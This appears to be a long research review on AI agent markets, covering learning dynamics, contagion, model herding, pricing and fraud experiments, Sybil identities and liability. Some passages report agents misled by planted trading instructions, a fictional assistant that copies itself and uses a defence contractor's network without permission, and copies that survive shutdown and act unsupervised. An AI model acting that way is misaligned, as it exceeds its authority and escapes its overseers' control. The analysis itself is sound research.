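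A cleverer method than averaging in pairs would reduce the error, but only to a limit. *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* derives a minimum error for any method of estimating the current members' average value. It holds even if agents have unlimited memory and know the rate of turnover. In the most favorable case, each agent occasionally receives a complete snapshot of the system, and a newcomer inherits its predecessor's information. With 1,000 agents, values that vary by 20 euros and 18 snapshots per stay, the error is then at least about 20 cents. This minimum is small because the values are independent and one agent's departure hardly affects the average of a thousand. An aggregate outcome can therefore be much easier to estimate than any one participant's position.

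### Learning that never converges

A market might fail to settle even if its participants never change, because natural ways of learning don't lead to equilibrium in most games, as Lykouris and colleagues note. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a 2011 paper on games with two players and many possible moves, generated games at random and let the players learn from experience. The players' strategies converged in some games, but in others they cycled or followed chaotic paths so complicated that they were effectively random.

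Players' strategies are less likely to settle when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) drew the payoffs of each game at random, held them fixed and followed the players' strategies as they learned. For games with very many possible actions, they calculated the range of learning settings that lead to a stable point. This range shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity, and they suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

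The result for random games shows that convergence can't be assumed just because every participant is learning, but it doesn't establish that large markets are chaotic. In a random game, one player's move has an arbitrary effect on everyone else, whereas the effects in a market follow a pattern. For example, a hotel that cuts its price takes guests from its rivals.

Chaos also doesn't necessarily destroy welfare. The proof for the road network assumes that agents have no regret but doesn't require their choices to settle, and the theorems on turnover work the same way. If a game has a low price of anarchy and its participants have low adaptive regret, their choices can fluctuate forever while average welfare stays within the bound. Someone could then forecast a minimum for welfare without being able to forecast next week's prices. The control-theory bound doesn't apply to chaotic markets,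 because it assumes a contracting system, which can't be chaotic.

### Do AI agents fit the assumptions?

In the main model of Lykouris and colleagues, departures do not depend on what happens in the market. But an owner is more likely to switch off an agent that loses money, and its exit can cause losses for others, as bankruptcies do in some simulated markets. However, most of the results still hold when an adversary picks who leaves, as long as the number leaving in one round is limited.

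Mass departures are the greater danger, since one owner can withdraw a whole fleet at once. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that lets agents follow a moving equilibrium by exchanging information with their neighbours. Any agent may enter, but the algorithm works only if no agent leaves at the same time as all its neighbours in its own coalition. The paper compares this rule to a company keeping some experienced staff in each department so that knowledge isn't lost, but the owner of a fleet has no reason to follow it.

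An update to a travel assistant can have the same effect as a mass departure. If the update erases what thousands of copies have learned about bidding, each copy has to start again like a newcomer.

The welfare theorems still hold when newcomers are copies, because they allow any sequence of arrivals. But copies undermine the result about averages, which requires independent values. Suppose the 1,000 agents are ten groups of 100 identical copies, and each group arrives and leaves together. The market then effectively has ten members when estimating the average, so the minimum error rises from about 20 cents to about 1.90 euros. The departure of one group can also shift the average noticeably.

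Low adaptive regret is the hardest requirement to check. Every participant has to meet it, and an agent built on a language model doesn't do so automatically. It may choose sensibly from a description of the market and still repeat a mistake that a simple learning rule would have corrected. Laboratory markets of language models can show how such agents behave in particular settings, but a guarantee has to cover every sequence of events. A developer could provide that guarantee by letting the model interpret the user's wishes and leaving repeated choices, such as how much to bid, to an algorithm like the one that Foster and colleagues analyse. That algorithm keeps only one number per option in memory. Lykouris and colleagues expect their results to weaken gradually if participants learn somewhat more slowly than assumed, so an imperfect learner wouldn't necessarily ruin the outcome.

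The results on turnover assume that after each round a participant can see what every alternative would have earned. A bidder in an auction can work this out if the auctioneer publishes the winning bids. An assistant that haggled privately with one hotel can't see what a tougher offer would have achieved, or what the hotel next door would have accepted. Foster and colleagues have results for participants who see only the outcome of their own choice, but those results are for a fixed population.

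Many agents, like the x402 wallets that were active for a single day, also won't stay in a market long enough to learn. The company behind such agents can learn instead, by pooling the experience of all the agents it has sent there. A market with thousands of short-lived agents may then have only a handful of participants that adapt, which are the companies. Pooling works better when users are similar, since a bid that suited one traveller may be a poor guide for the next.

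## How do changing connections turn small shocks into large ones?

The control-theory bound on how far a market can be from equilibrium depends on the size of the disturbance at each step, which in turn depends on how participants are connected. If a burst pipe closes one hotel for a week, its guests may move next door, or prices may swing across the city. The outcome depends on who trades with the hotel, who uses the same booking software and who watches its prices.

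### Three kinds of link

A trading link joins two participants when one buys from or owes money to the other. Suppose a tour operator's agent reserves 50 hotel rooms on credit and the operator then goes bankrupt. The hotel loses the income and may fail to pay its own suppliers. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) distinguishes losses like these, which spread from borrower to lender, from cash shortages, which spread from lender to borrower. For example, a hotel short of cash might demand early payment from every tour operator it deals with.

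Participants have a shared dependency if they rely on the same model, tool, data source or payment service, even if they never deal with one another. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured what shopping agents chose before and after an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products stayed the same, but different brands of office lamp and toilet paper became the best sellers, and a Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. If many shoppers used that model, sellers would see demand change suddenly for reasons unrelated to their products or their customers' tastes. The fee that x402's largest facilitator introduced in January 2026 was a similar shock, because it affected payers that had no dealings with each other.

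Finally, many participants may respond to a shared signal, such as a price, a rating or a news report. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020), a survey of the economics of banking crises, describes two ways in which trouble spreads through signals. A failing bank may have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers their price and makes every other holder of the same assets poorer. Investors who see one bank fail may also start to doubt similar banks. Unlike a model update, a price results from participants' own trades. Their responses to today's price change tomorrow's price, so a small movement can reinforce itself.

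A map of only one kind of link can therefore be misleading. One facilitator relays most x402 payments, so a single outage could stop several large hubs at once. A map of shared payers would miss this risk, because the hubs rarely have payers in common, which would suggest that trouble at one could not reach another. Different kinds of link also reinforce each other. Jackson and Pernoud describe two banks that have lent to each other and hold similar investments. Both are weak at the same time, a hurried sale by one hurts the other, and a default then causes the other to fail, even if none of these problems alone would have done so.

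### Two sellers and restless buyers

In an open market, trading links change, and how fast they change can determine whether a shock fades or grows. In an invented example, each of a fixed group of travellers' assistants books one of two similar hotels, A or B, every week. Here d is the gap between the hotels' shares of demand. If A has 52% of the bookings and B has 48%, d is 4 percentage points. The busier hotel charges k·d more than the other. If k is 1 euro per point, A costs 4 euros more than B.

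In each round, a share s of the assistants reconsider and the rest stay where they are. Those that reconsider favour the cheaper hotel, so the gap among them becomes −b·k·d, where b measures how strongly they respond to price. If b is 4 points per euro, a price difference of 4 euros produces a gap of −16 points, which means that 42% of them choose A and 58% choose B. The new overall gap is the weighted average of the two groups:

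(1 − s)·d + s·(−b·k·d) = d·(1 − s(1 + bk))

Each round therefore multiplies d by 1 − s(1 + bk). In this example bk is 4, and the result depends on how many assistants reconsider:

- If s is 0.3, the multiplier is −0.5. The gap goes from 4 points to −2, then 1, then −0.5, and the market settles.
- If s is 0.5, the multiplier is −1.5. The gap goes from 4 points to −6, then 9, then −13.5, and the swings grow until every assistant that reconsiders picks the cheaper hotel. The gap can't keep growing after that, and the hotels take turns at having about two thirds of the guests.

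The hotels, the travellers' tastes and the equilibrium (an even split) are the same in both cases. The only difference is that more assistants move at once. Each chooses sensibly at the posted price but doesn't account for the others making the same choice. In control theory terms, the market contracts only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which here means that s must be below 0.4.

AI assistants could push a market past this limit because they can check prices far more often than people do, which raises s, and can act on a difference of a single euro, which raises b. If b doubled in the example, the limit on s would fall from 40% to about 22%.

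But speed alone does no harm if hotels update their prices often enough, because whether the gap grows depends on how many assistants move between updates. If only 10% of assistants reconsidered between updates, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the gap would shrink smoothly. The illustration also leaves out much that would calm a real market, such as loyal guests, full hotels and managers who notice the swings and stop reacting to them.

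### The Crash

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what happens when language models set prices. In an experiment called The Crash, five firms sell an identical good for 365 simulated days. About 30 of the 50 consumers shop each day, following a simple rule: each looks at a random selection of firms and buys from the cheapest. Each firm pays $1 per unit for the good and $2 a day in overheads, and leaves permanently when its cash drops below zero. The researchers ran each setting three times, so each result covers 15 firms.

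They varied the number of firms that each customer compares, which determines how much a firm gains from a price cut. If customers see only one firm, a lower price attracts no customers from rivals, and each firm gets about six customers a day. If customers compare three of the five firms and all the prices differ, the cheapest firm is among those three 60% of the time and gets 18 customers a day. The next cheapest gets nine, the third gets three, and the two most expensive get none. If customers compare all five, the cheapest firm gets all 30.

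When customers compared three firms, the bankruptcy rate was 0.87 for firms run by Gemini 3 Flash, 0.67 for GPT 5.4 and 0.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Only two of the 15 survived, so at least one of the three markets ended with no sellers. The Sonnet firms settled on prices of about 1.9 times the cost of the good, and those prices moved very little. The rules were identical, so an observer who knew the costs, the customers and the number of firms would still have needed to know which model set the prices to predict the outcome.

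Karten and colleagues then gave some of the firms instructions to stabilise the market. A stabilising firm must never sell below cost, must hold its price when competitors cut theirs, and should buy only as much stock as it expects to sell. It also reviews its best past days before each decision. These instructions helped less as customers compared more firms:

| Firms each customer compares | Stabilising firms, out of five | Bankruptcy rate |
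|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 for Gemini, 0.13 for GPT and Sonnet |
| 3 | 3 | Above 0.80 for Gemini and GPT |
| 3 | 5 | 0.07 for Gemini |
| 5 | 5 | Above 0.65 for all three models |

In the last row every firm has instructions not to sell below cost, and most still fail. The simulation's rules may explain why. When customers see every price, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day. Each firm also pays a daily tax of 5% of its cash. With that tax and the overheads, a firm that sold nothing would use up its initial $500 in about 50 days. A real firm with savings, or with a product that some customers prefer, would last longer. The Crash is therefore good evidence that price competition gets harsher when customers can compare more prices, but its bankruptcy rates are a poor guide to how many real firms would fail.

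After the bankruptcies, average prices ended at 3.4 times cost in the Gemini markets and 3.7 times in the GPT markets, because the survivors had little or no competition left. Firms could leave these markets, but no new ones could enter to challenge the survivors. In an open market, such high margins would attract new firms, and The Crash can't show whether those firms would bring prices down or start another round of undercutting.

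Training worked better than instructions alone. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a stabilising firm, and did the same for buyers in a separate experiment on fraud. When trained firms were in the market, 68% of their ordinary competitors survived, compared with none before the training. A firm that reliably holds its price gives the others less reason to keep cutting theirs. The training markets lasted only 32 days, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold for a year.

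### The Flash Crash of 2010

Simple trading programs had already produced a crash in a real market. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale was the largest change in any trader's daily position in that market so far that year, but it reflected no bad news about the companies in the index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts to reconstruct what followed.

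The program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it tried to sell 1,800 in the next. Because every resale of a contract counted as volume, a burst of trading among other participants could make the program sell faster, even if none of them wanted to keep what they bought.

When sellers arrive before buyers, someone has to hold the contracts in the meantime. High-frequency traders and market makers did much of this in this market, but they held very few contracts at a time. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused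 trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

By that time the shock had moved from the futures market to the stock market, because some traders had bought the cheap futures and, to balance their positions, sold shares and funds that track the same index. Falling share prices then set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

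Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders bought and sold in the same relation to price changes during the fall as on the three days before, and still refused to hold large stocks. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices were dropping sharply. Their strategy had worked without incident for three days but was inadequate for an unusually large sale, and no observer could have learned that by watching them on an ordinary day. Tomašev and colleagues treat the episode as a warning for agent economies, since a similar crash among agents could spread to the wider economy if the boundary between the two is permeable.

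### Do more links absorb shocks or spread them?

A participant with many partners is exposed to more possible failures, but it loses less when any one partner fails. Jackson and Pernoud use an example of identical banks to show how these effects compete. Each bank has investments worth 12 and has lent 10 to other banks. It owes 10 to depositors and 10 to other banks, which leaves 2 to absorb losses.

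Suppose one bank's investments fall to 8. It goes bankrupt and repays nothing on at least one of its loans. If every bank has four partners, each loan is worth 2.5, so the lender loses more than its cushion and also fails. Its own lenders are then in the same position, and the failures continue. If every bank has ten partners, each loan is worth only 1, and the lender survives. Contagion is therefore worst at a moderate number of links, because banks with no links can't pass losses to each other.

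But this protection depends on the partners not suffering losses at the same time. If the lender's investments also fall from 12 to 10, its cushion is gone and losing a loan of 1 is enough to ruin it, so having ten partners is little safer than having four.

The size of the shock also matters. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove that dense links protect a system from one bank's loss only up to a threshold, which equals the spare funds of all the banks combined. Suppose ten banks each have 2 million euros left after paying depositors and other outside creditors, who come first. The threshold is then 20 million. If the debts between banks are large enough to pass losses on, the number of failures works out as follows:

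| Pattern of debts | One bank loses 15 million | One bank loses 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, where each bank owes only the next | 7 banks fail | 10 banks fail |
| Every bank owes every other bank equally | 1 bank fails | 10 banks fails |
| Two separate groups of five, densely linked inside | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

When one bank loses 15 million in the fully linked system, it covers 2 million itself and passes 13 million on to nine others. Each of them loses about 1.4 million, which it can afford. When the loss is 25 million, each of the nine loses about 2.6 million, and all of them fail. Two separate groups of five do worse than the fully linked system after the 15 million loss because five banks can absorb less than ten. They do better after the 25 million loss because it can't reach the other group, and the outside creditors of the failing banks absorb the rest.

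No pattern of links is therefore best for every shock, and choosing one is harder in an open market because no one knows the total of spare funds, which changes as participants come and go. The theorem also assumes that links stay fixed while losses spread, but real participants can leave. Jackson and Pernoud describe how banks that fear a recession stop lending, which weakens businesses and other banks and so justifies the fear. An agent that can change partners in seconds may escape a loss that would have ruined it, but if thousands do the same, a sound business can lose its funding before anyone has checked its accounts.

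These models apply only where participants owe each other money. An agent that pays for data on delivery, as on x402, leaves no debt that a bankruptcy could wipe out. Chains of default will become a greater risk if agents begin to trade on credit, take deposits or sell services in advance. Until then, shocks are more likely to spread through shared dependencies and signals.

### Agents that act alike

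Copies of one model share its faults, but different models may share them too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each decision, they removed the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and then compared what was left. If those leftover parts were independent, they would cancel out in a large market. If they have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

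(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent. The first term disappears as N grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number. On those figures, a million agents are about as erratic on average as two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. A market that mixes models from several companies may therefore be less diverse than it looks. The evidence is still thin, since all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. The weakest model was very small, and if its answers were less consistent, its measured correlation with any other model would be lower. Part of the trend may reflect this kind of noise in the weaker models.

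Acting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The agents all saw roughly what the asset was worth and traded towards that value.

Then the researchers added eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The commentary also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so some of the error comes from agents following them. Each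 market contained only one kind of model, so the results don't show how much a mixture would have helped.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three recent models trade and had hundreds of simulated agents copy those decisions. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. A false headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived together. This would correspond to an s close to 1 in the hotel illustration.

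Shopping agents may be similarly uniform. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) collects early evidence that their purchases vary less than people's and concentrate on a few products. It suggests that models reproduce average tastes from their training data, and that developers train them on overlapping text with related methods. If one model stops choosing a seller's products, several others could therefore do the same. Reid and colleagues warn that failures in open environments appear across the whole population, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. For example, a hotel can list its rooms on several booking platforms, but it can't make its guests' assistants run on different models.

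*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes experiments at the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Another study in the survey found that models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their instructions or background material. The Federal Reserve result is compatible with the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured, because herding means following other traders, and agents that ignore each other can still reach the same decision from the same news. Less herding would protect a market more if its agents had different sources of information than if they all read the same feed.

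Economists could apply standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, but none of the studies in the survey has done so. Such trading has already started, and according to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 trading accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

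## What becomes of reputation and liability when participants can leave and return under new names?

Easy entry and exit weaken the two things that usually discourage sellers from cheating. A seller with a bad reputation loses customers, and a victim can go to court. Both depend on being able to identify the seller by name after the sale. In agent markets the link between name and seller is often weak, because one owner can run dozens of accounts, as on Moltbook, or hundreds of wallets, as on x402.

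### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a simple game to work out what happens when anyone can change names for free. In each round, participants trade in random pairs. If both deal honestly, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some participants leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

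If names are permanent, a mild rule keeps almost everyone honest: participants deal honestly with anyone who followed the rule in the last round and cheat anyone who broke it. Cheating then earns an extra 1 today but leaves the cheater 2 worse off in the next round, with a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1. This deters cheating as long as a participant has at least an even chance of staying for another round.

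If participants can change names at will, one can cheat, take a new name and appear to the next partner as an innocent newcomer. Friedman and Resnick mention a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members discovered the deception, she moved on to other groups with new stories. In another case, a girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies. The group began collecting information to verify that its members were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

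The same thing happens in the game. To keep people honest, an old name must be worth more than a new one by at least the profit from cheating once. Participants can achieve this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means dealing honestly with established participants who may cheat them without penalty. If participants stay for a long time, established ones need to cheat newcomers only about half the time. Each time they do, the newcomer loses 2 and the established participant gains an extra 1, so the market as a whole loses 1.

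In practice, dues are usually less blatant. A new seller on an auction site may have to accept lower prices, and a new buyer may have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller ships. People who traded playing cards online expected traders without a reputation to send their cards first.

Punishing innocent newcomers only when someone cheated in the previous round would spare few of them, because in a large market someone makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no rule does noticeably better than imposing dues on every newcomer if the market is large, participants occasionally make mistakes and names are free. Their result covers every equilibrium of the game, so it is much stronger than an observation that people happen to distrust strangers.

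The share of possible gains lost rises with turnover. Each participant loses about half a unit over its whole stay, which is 0.5% of the possible gains if the average stay is 100 rounds and 11% if it is five. When turnover exceeds about 38% a round, the formula would require established participants to cheat newcomers more than 100% of the time, so one round of being cheated is no longer enough to deter anyone from misbehaving and returning under a new name. Many x402 wallets were active for only one day, and participants in a market with such short stays have little time to benefit from a good reputation.

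### Why distinct identities are hard to prove

Dues also depend on the public history being true. A participant with several names can trade with itself and pay itself the dues, which costs almost nothing. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers identities A, B, C and D and has the first three report good experiences with D. Another agent that looks up D then finds what appear to be three satisfied customers. Identities that look like separate participants but are run by one party are called Sybil identities. A fraudster can run them side by side while also using identity resets to replace bad names with new ones.

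A market could try to test whether two names belong to different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed why this is difficult when strangers meet over a network and no trusted authority issues identities. A participant can test names directly or rely on others to vouch for them, and both methods have serious weaknesses.

The only direct test of whether two names belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do for both at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But a company with 1,000 times the computing power of the smallest honest participant can pass the test under 1,000 names. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it shuts out the smallest participants first. All the names must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise, one party can use the same computers to pass under one name after another, without limit.

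Requiring existing names to vouch for new ones is no safer. If a new name needs ten others to vouch for it, any ten that collude can admit as many false names as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal computing power can get many names accepted if honest participants test names at different times. In a market with 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can present a different name to each group of ten, get all ten to vouch for it, and end up with 100 accepted names.

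Douceur concludes that, without a trusted issuer of identities, a large system could prevent one participant from posing as many only under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, they would have to test every name at the same moment, and each new name would need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. The issuer can be implicit, as when a system identifies computers by their internet addresses and so relies on whoever allocates those addresses.

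The argument rules out a guarantee that each name belongs to a different participant, but a market may be able to tolerate some false names if they cost more than they earn. The assumption of equal resources is especially poor for an agent market, where participants range from someone's assistant running on a laptop to a company with a data centre.

### What a new name has to cost

An entry fee is the simplest way to charge for a new name. Suppose a dishonest seller makes $50 on each false sale, and bad reviews make the name useless after six sales. The seller earns $300 per name, so the fee must exceed $300 to deter it from buying another. An honest seller with a margin of $5 per sale pays the same fee and needs more than 60 sales to recover it. One that expects to make only 40 sales would lose more than $100 by entering, so it stays away. Dues, the profit a newcomer gives up before customers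 trust it, have a similar effect without a formal fee, because an honest newcomer may have to give up its whole margin on 60 sales.

The number 60 is the product of two figures that a market can influence to different degrees. A false sale earns ten times as much as an honest one, and the fraud lasts for six sales. If buyers exposed the fraud after two sales, a fee just above $100 would deter it, and an honest seller would recover the fee in about 20 sales. Copying raises the required fee. If 100 copies of an agent sell under one name at the same moment, they can make 100 false sales before the first review appears. Those sales earn $5,000, and a fee high enough to deter the fraud would cost an honest seller the margin on 1,000 sales.

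A market could limit newcomers to small deals, which would reduce what someone can earn under a false name. Friedman and Resnick find this less efficient than dues, because established participants receive part of what newcomers lose through dues, while nobody gains from the deals that the limit prevents.

An entry fee is also harder on poor participants than on wealthy ones. Friedman and Resnick consider a market where a given sum matters 100 times as much to the poor as to the wealthy. In that market, a fee large enough for the wealthy to notice would keep the poor out. Distributing the fees among all participants would not fully solve this, because those who leave early would recover less than they paid, and others might stay only to collect their share. A refundable bond is another option, but someone must have the authority to decide who forfeits it.

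In an agent market, the fee would fall hardest on honest agents that exist for one task. If the market instead charged each owner once, the owner could spread the fee over thousands of tasks. But the market would then have to know which agents share an owner, which Sybil identities conceal.

### The Lemon Market

Karten and colleagues tested both kinds of identity fraud in the Lemon Market, a companion experiment to The Crash. Language models play 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars over 50 steps. The experiment is named after the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", bad cars that buyers can't tell from good ones. A buyer sees up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and usually the seller's reputation score, and can buy one car or pass. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. The seller's score reflects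 the last ten votes.

A single dishonest principal runs some of the sellers. All of its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and writes the listings in five styles so that they don't look alike. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, and prices for cars in mint condition start at $42,500, so one bad purchase can cost a buyer more than $37,000. When a false seller's score drops below 0.3, the principal replaces that identity with a new one that has a score of 0.8.

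False sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the 12 sellers, and 10–17% when they were nine, depending on which model did the buying. Even the higher share is small for three quarters of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about 10 per step with three false sellers to 6 with nine, so half of the buyers passed in a typical step.

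Some of this drop would have happened even if buyers could recognise every false seller, because the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three. If each seller had one listing, a buyer would see only false listings about one time in six. The fall in bids is therefore consistent with Friedman and Resnick's argument that honest participants bear part of the harm when names are easy to replace, but it doesn't measure that harm.

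Each new name started with a score of 0.8, so it got the benefit of the doubt instead of having to earn trust first. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the false ones averaged 0.4–0.5, but ordinary buyers didn't use this difference consistently. They could have refused every seller whose score was not close to perfect. In this market, that would have done little harm once the honest sellers had established themselves, because the only new names were false ones. In an open market, the same policy would shut out every honest newcomer. The researchers also ran markets with hidden scores, but none in which false sellers had to keep their names, so the results don't separate the effect of resetting scores from that of running many identities at once.

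Karten and colleagues made some buyers more sceptical by instructing them to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed quality, check the seller's score against the description and look for patterns across listings. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, the false sellers' share of revenue fell by about 30% of its original value. The number of bids stayed about the same, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

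The researchers also trained a small model as a sceptical buyer. It detected 92% of false sellers, up from 88% before training. Its purchase rate from false sellers was 11%, but a low rate alone doesn't show good judgment, since a buyer that never bought anything would score zero. The trained model's purchase rate from honest sellers was between 17% and 33%, so it did prefer them, but it also turned down many honest offers. The improvement in detection is also modest, since the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. Because the other 11 buyers in each training market were untrained, the experiment can't show what would happen to honest sellers if every buyer were this cautious.

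### When is a copy a newcomer?

A market that charges newcomers, or distrusts them, needs a rule for deciding who is new. In Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, the answer depended on whether the rules treated a copy as a new supplier, as licensed capacity or as a successor. The same rules determine who has to do the work and who gets paid. If a copy disappeared halfway through a task, the customer's position would be quite different in each case:

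| The copy is | Who owes the work | Who gets the fee | Likely result if the copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | The customer has a claim against a supplier that no longer exists |
| Licensed capacity | A temporary agent with no account | The original owner | The customer has no claim on the owner, unless a contract or a court creates one |
| A successor | The copy and its relatives jointly | Whichever of them does the work | The relatives still owe the work |

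The last column follows from the rules, since every task in the simulation succeeded. Under licensing, the original owner collects the fee, while the duty falls on something that owns nothing and vanishes after one task. An owner who wanted to avoid responsibility would prefer this version. Shared duties protect the customer better, but they could also make one copy liable for another's mistake. Successors inherited no money, but this made no difference in the simulation because all the original providers started with none. In practice, a successor that takes on a duty without any money may be unable to compensate a customer.

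Reputation is harder to assign when agents can be copied. A copy of a proven agent that starts without a record has to earn trust again even though its skill is identical, which wastes a supplier known to be good. But if every copy inherits the record, the owner can make 1,000 copies of one trusted agent and cheat through all of them. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit reputation or liabilities.

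Spending limits pose a similar problem, and *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) works out a solution. If an agent that may spend 100 units splits into two, and the system checks each copy separately against the parent's limit, the pair can spend 200. In the paper's design, a split divides whatever the parent has left, for example 50 units each. When one agent replaces another, the system blocks the old one at the same instant as it activates the new one, so the two can never spend at once. Restoring an old version creates a new participant and does not restore money already spent. When the owner withdraws a permission, every descendant that relies on it loses it too, including copies that were offline at the time.

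Zhu and Wang tested the design on 32 cases, and it allowed and refused actions as intended in all of them. But it works only if every protected action passes through a checkpoint that consults a shared, tamper-proof ledger. A payment network could require this for its own payments. In an open economy, a copy could trade through a channel that doesn't use the ledger.

A good record can also outlast the agent that earned it, because an owner can sell the account or put a different model behind it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, which would create a market for reputation. They also point out that if records were permanent, an agent that once broke a contract by accident might never get work again, and customers might all crowd towards a few agents with long histories. Erasing old records would help newcomers but let some cheats start afresh. They cite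 a model of record manipulation in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive when lives are of medium length. Staying longer therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour if participants can alter their own records.

### Claims against an agent that has gone

Suppose a lighting company's agent sells a hotel 200 lamps with a two-year warranty, and the company switches the agent off a month later. The company is still bound by the warranty. Under current law the agent was never a party to the contract, and the ordinary rules of agency bind the company, as principal, to whatever the agent agreed to within its authority. The company also still owes its existing debts, as it would if a human salesperson had resigned.

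The hotel may still find it harder to enforce its rights. The agent's memory may have contained the only full record of what it promised, and a new agent under the same name may have no record at all. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations deal with each other, each side keeps its own logs and an investigator may be unable to combine them.

The two sides may also disagree about what the agent had authority to do. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. On a marketplace, the buyer could use the dispute process, but an open environment may not have one, and the seller has already acted on the deal in good faith. According to Hadfield and Koh,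 a principal is liable for acts within an agent's apparent authority as well as its actual authority, so the buyer might have to pay. The limits of an agent's authority are unclear when its instruction is as general as "go make $1 million".

A legal claim against a principal who can't be found still exists, but it may be worthless. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists principals who are in another jurisdiction, dead, hard to locate or without assets for a court to take. It gives a fictional case set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant sends out 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits the man because some of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheapest agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved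 the connection.

Such confusion can be deliberate. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who uses agents risks liability, and so has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

Payment on delivery limits the harm from a missing principal, as it does from a bankruptcy. But a customer who pays in advance, or pays extra for a warranty, relies on the seller still existing later, and an identity reset can make the prepayment or warranty worthless even if every past sale was honest. The defence contractor is worse off because it never chose to deal with the agents and had no chance to check their reputation or refuse them credit.

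An agent may also keep running after its principal thinks it has stopped. Reid and colleagues describe copies that survive a shutdown and keep acting without supervision, while the organisation that first deployed them can still be held responsible for what they do. Closing its account may not end that responsibility. The organisation would have to show that a copy acted outside its authority, possibly without records of what the copy did.

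Tracing every agent to a person would make more claims collectable. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and argue that it isn't enough, because even careful owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever caused the harm. They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. Likewise, fining one copy of an agent does little if other copies pursue the same goal with money the fine can't reach.

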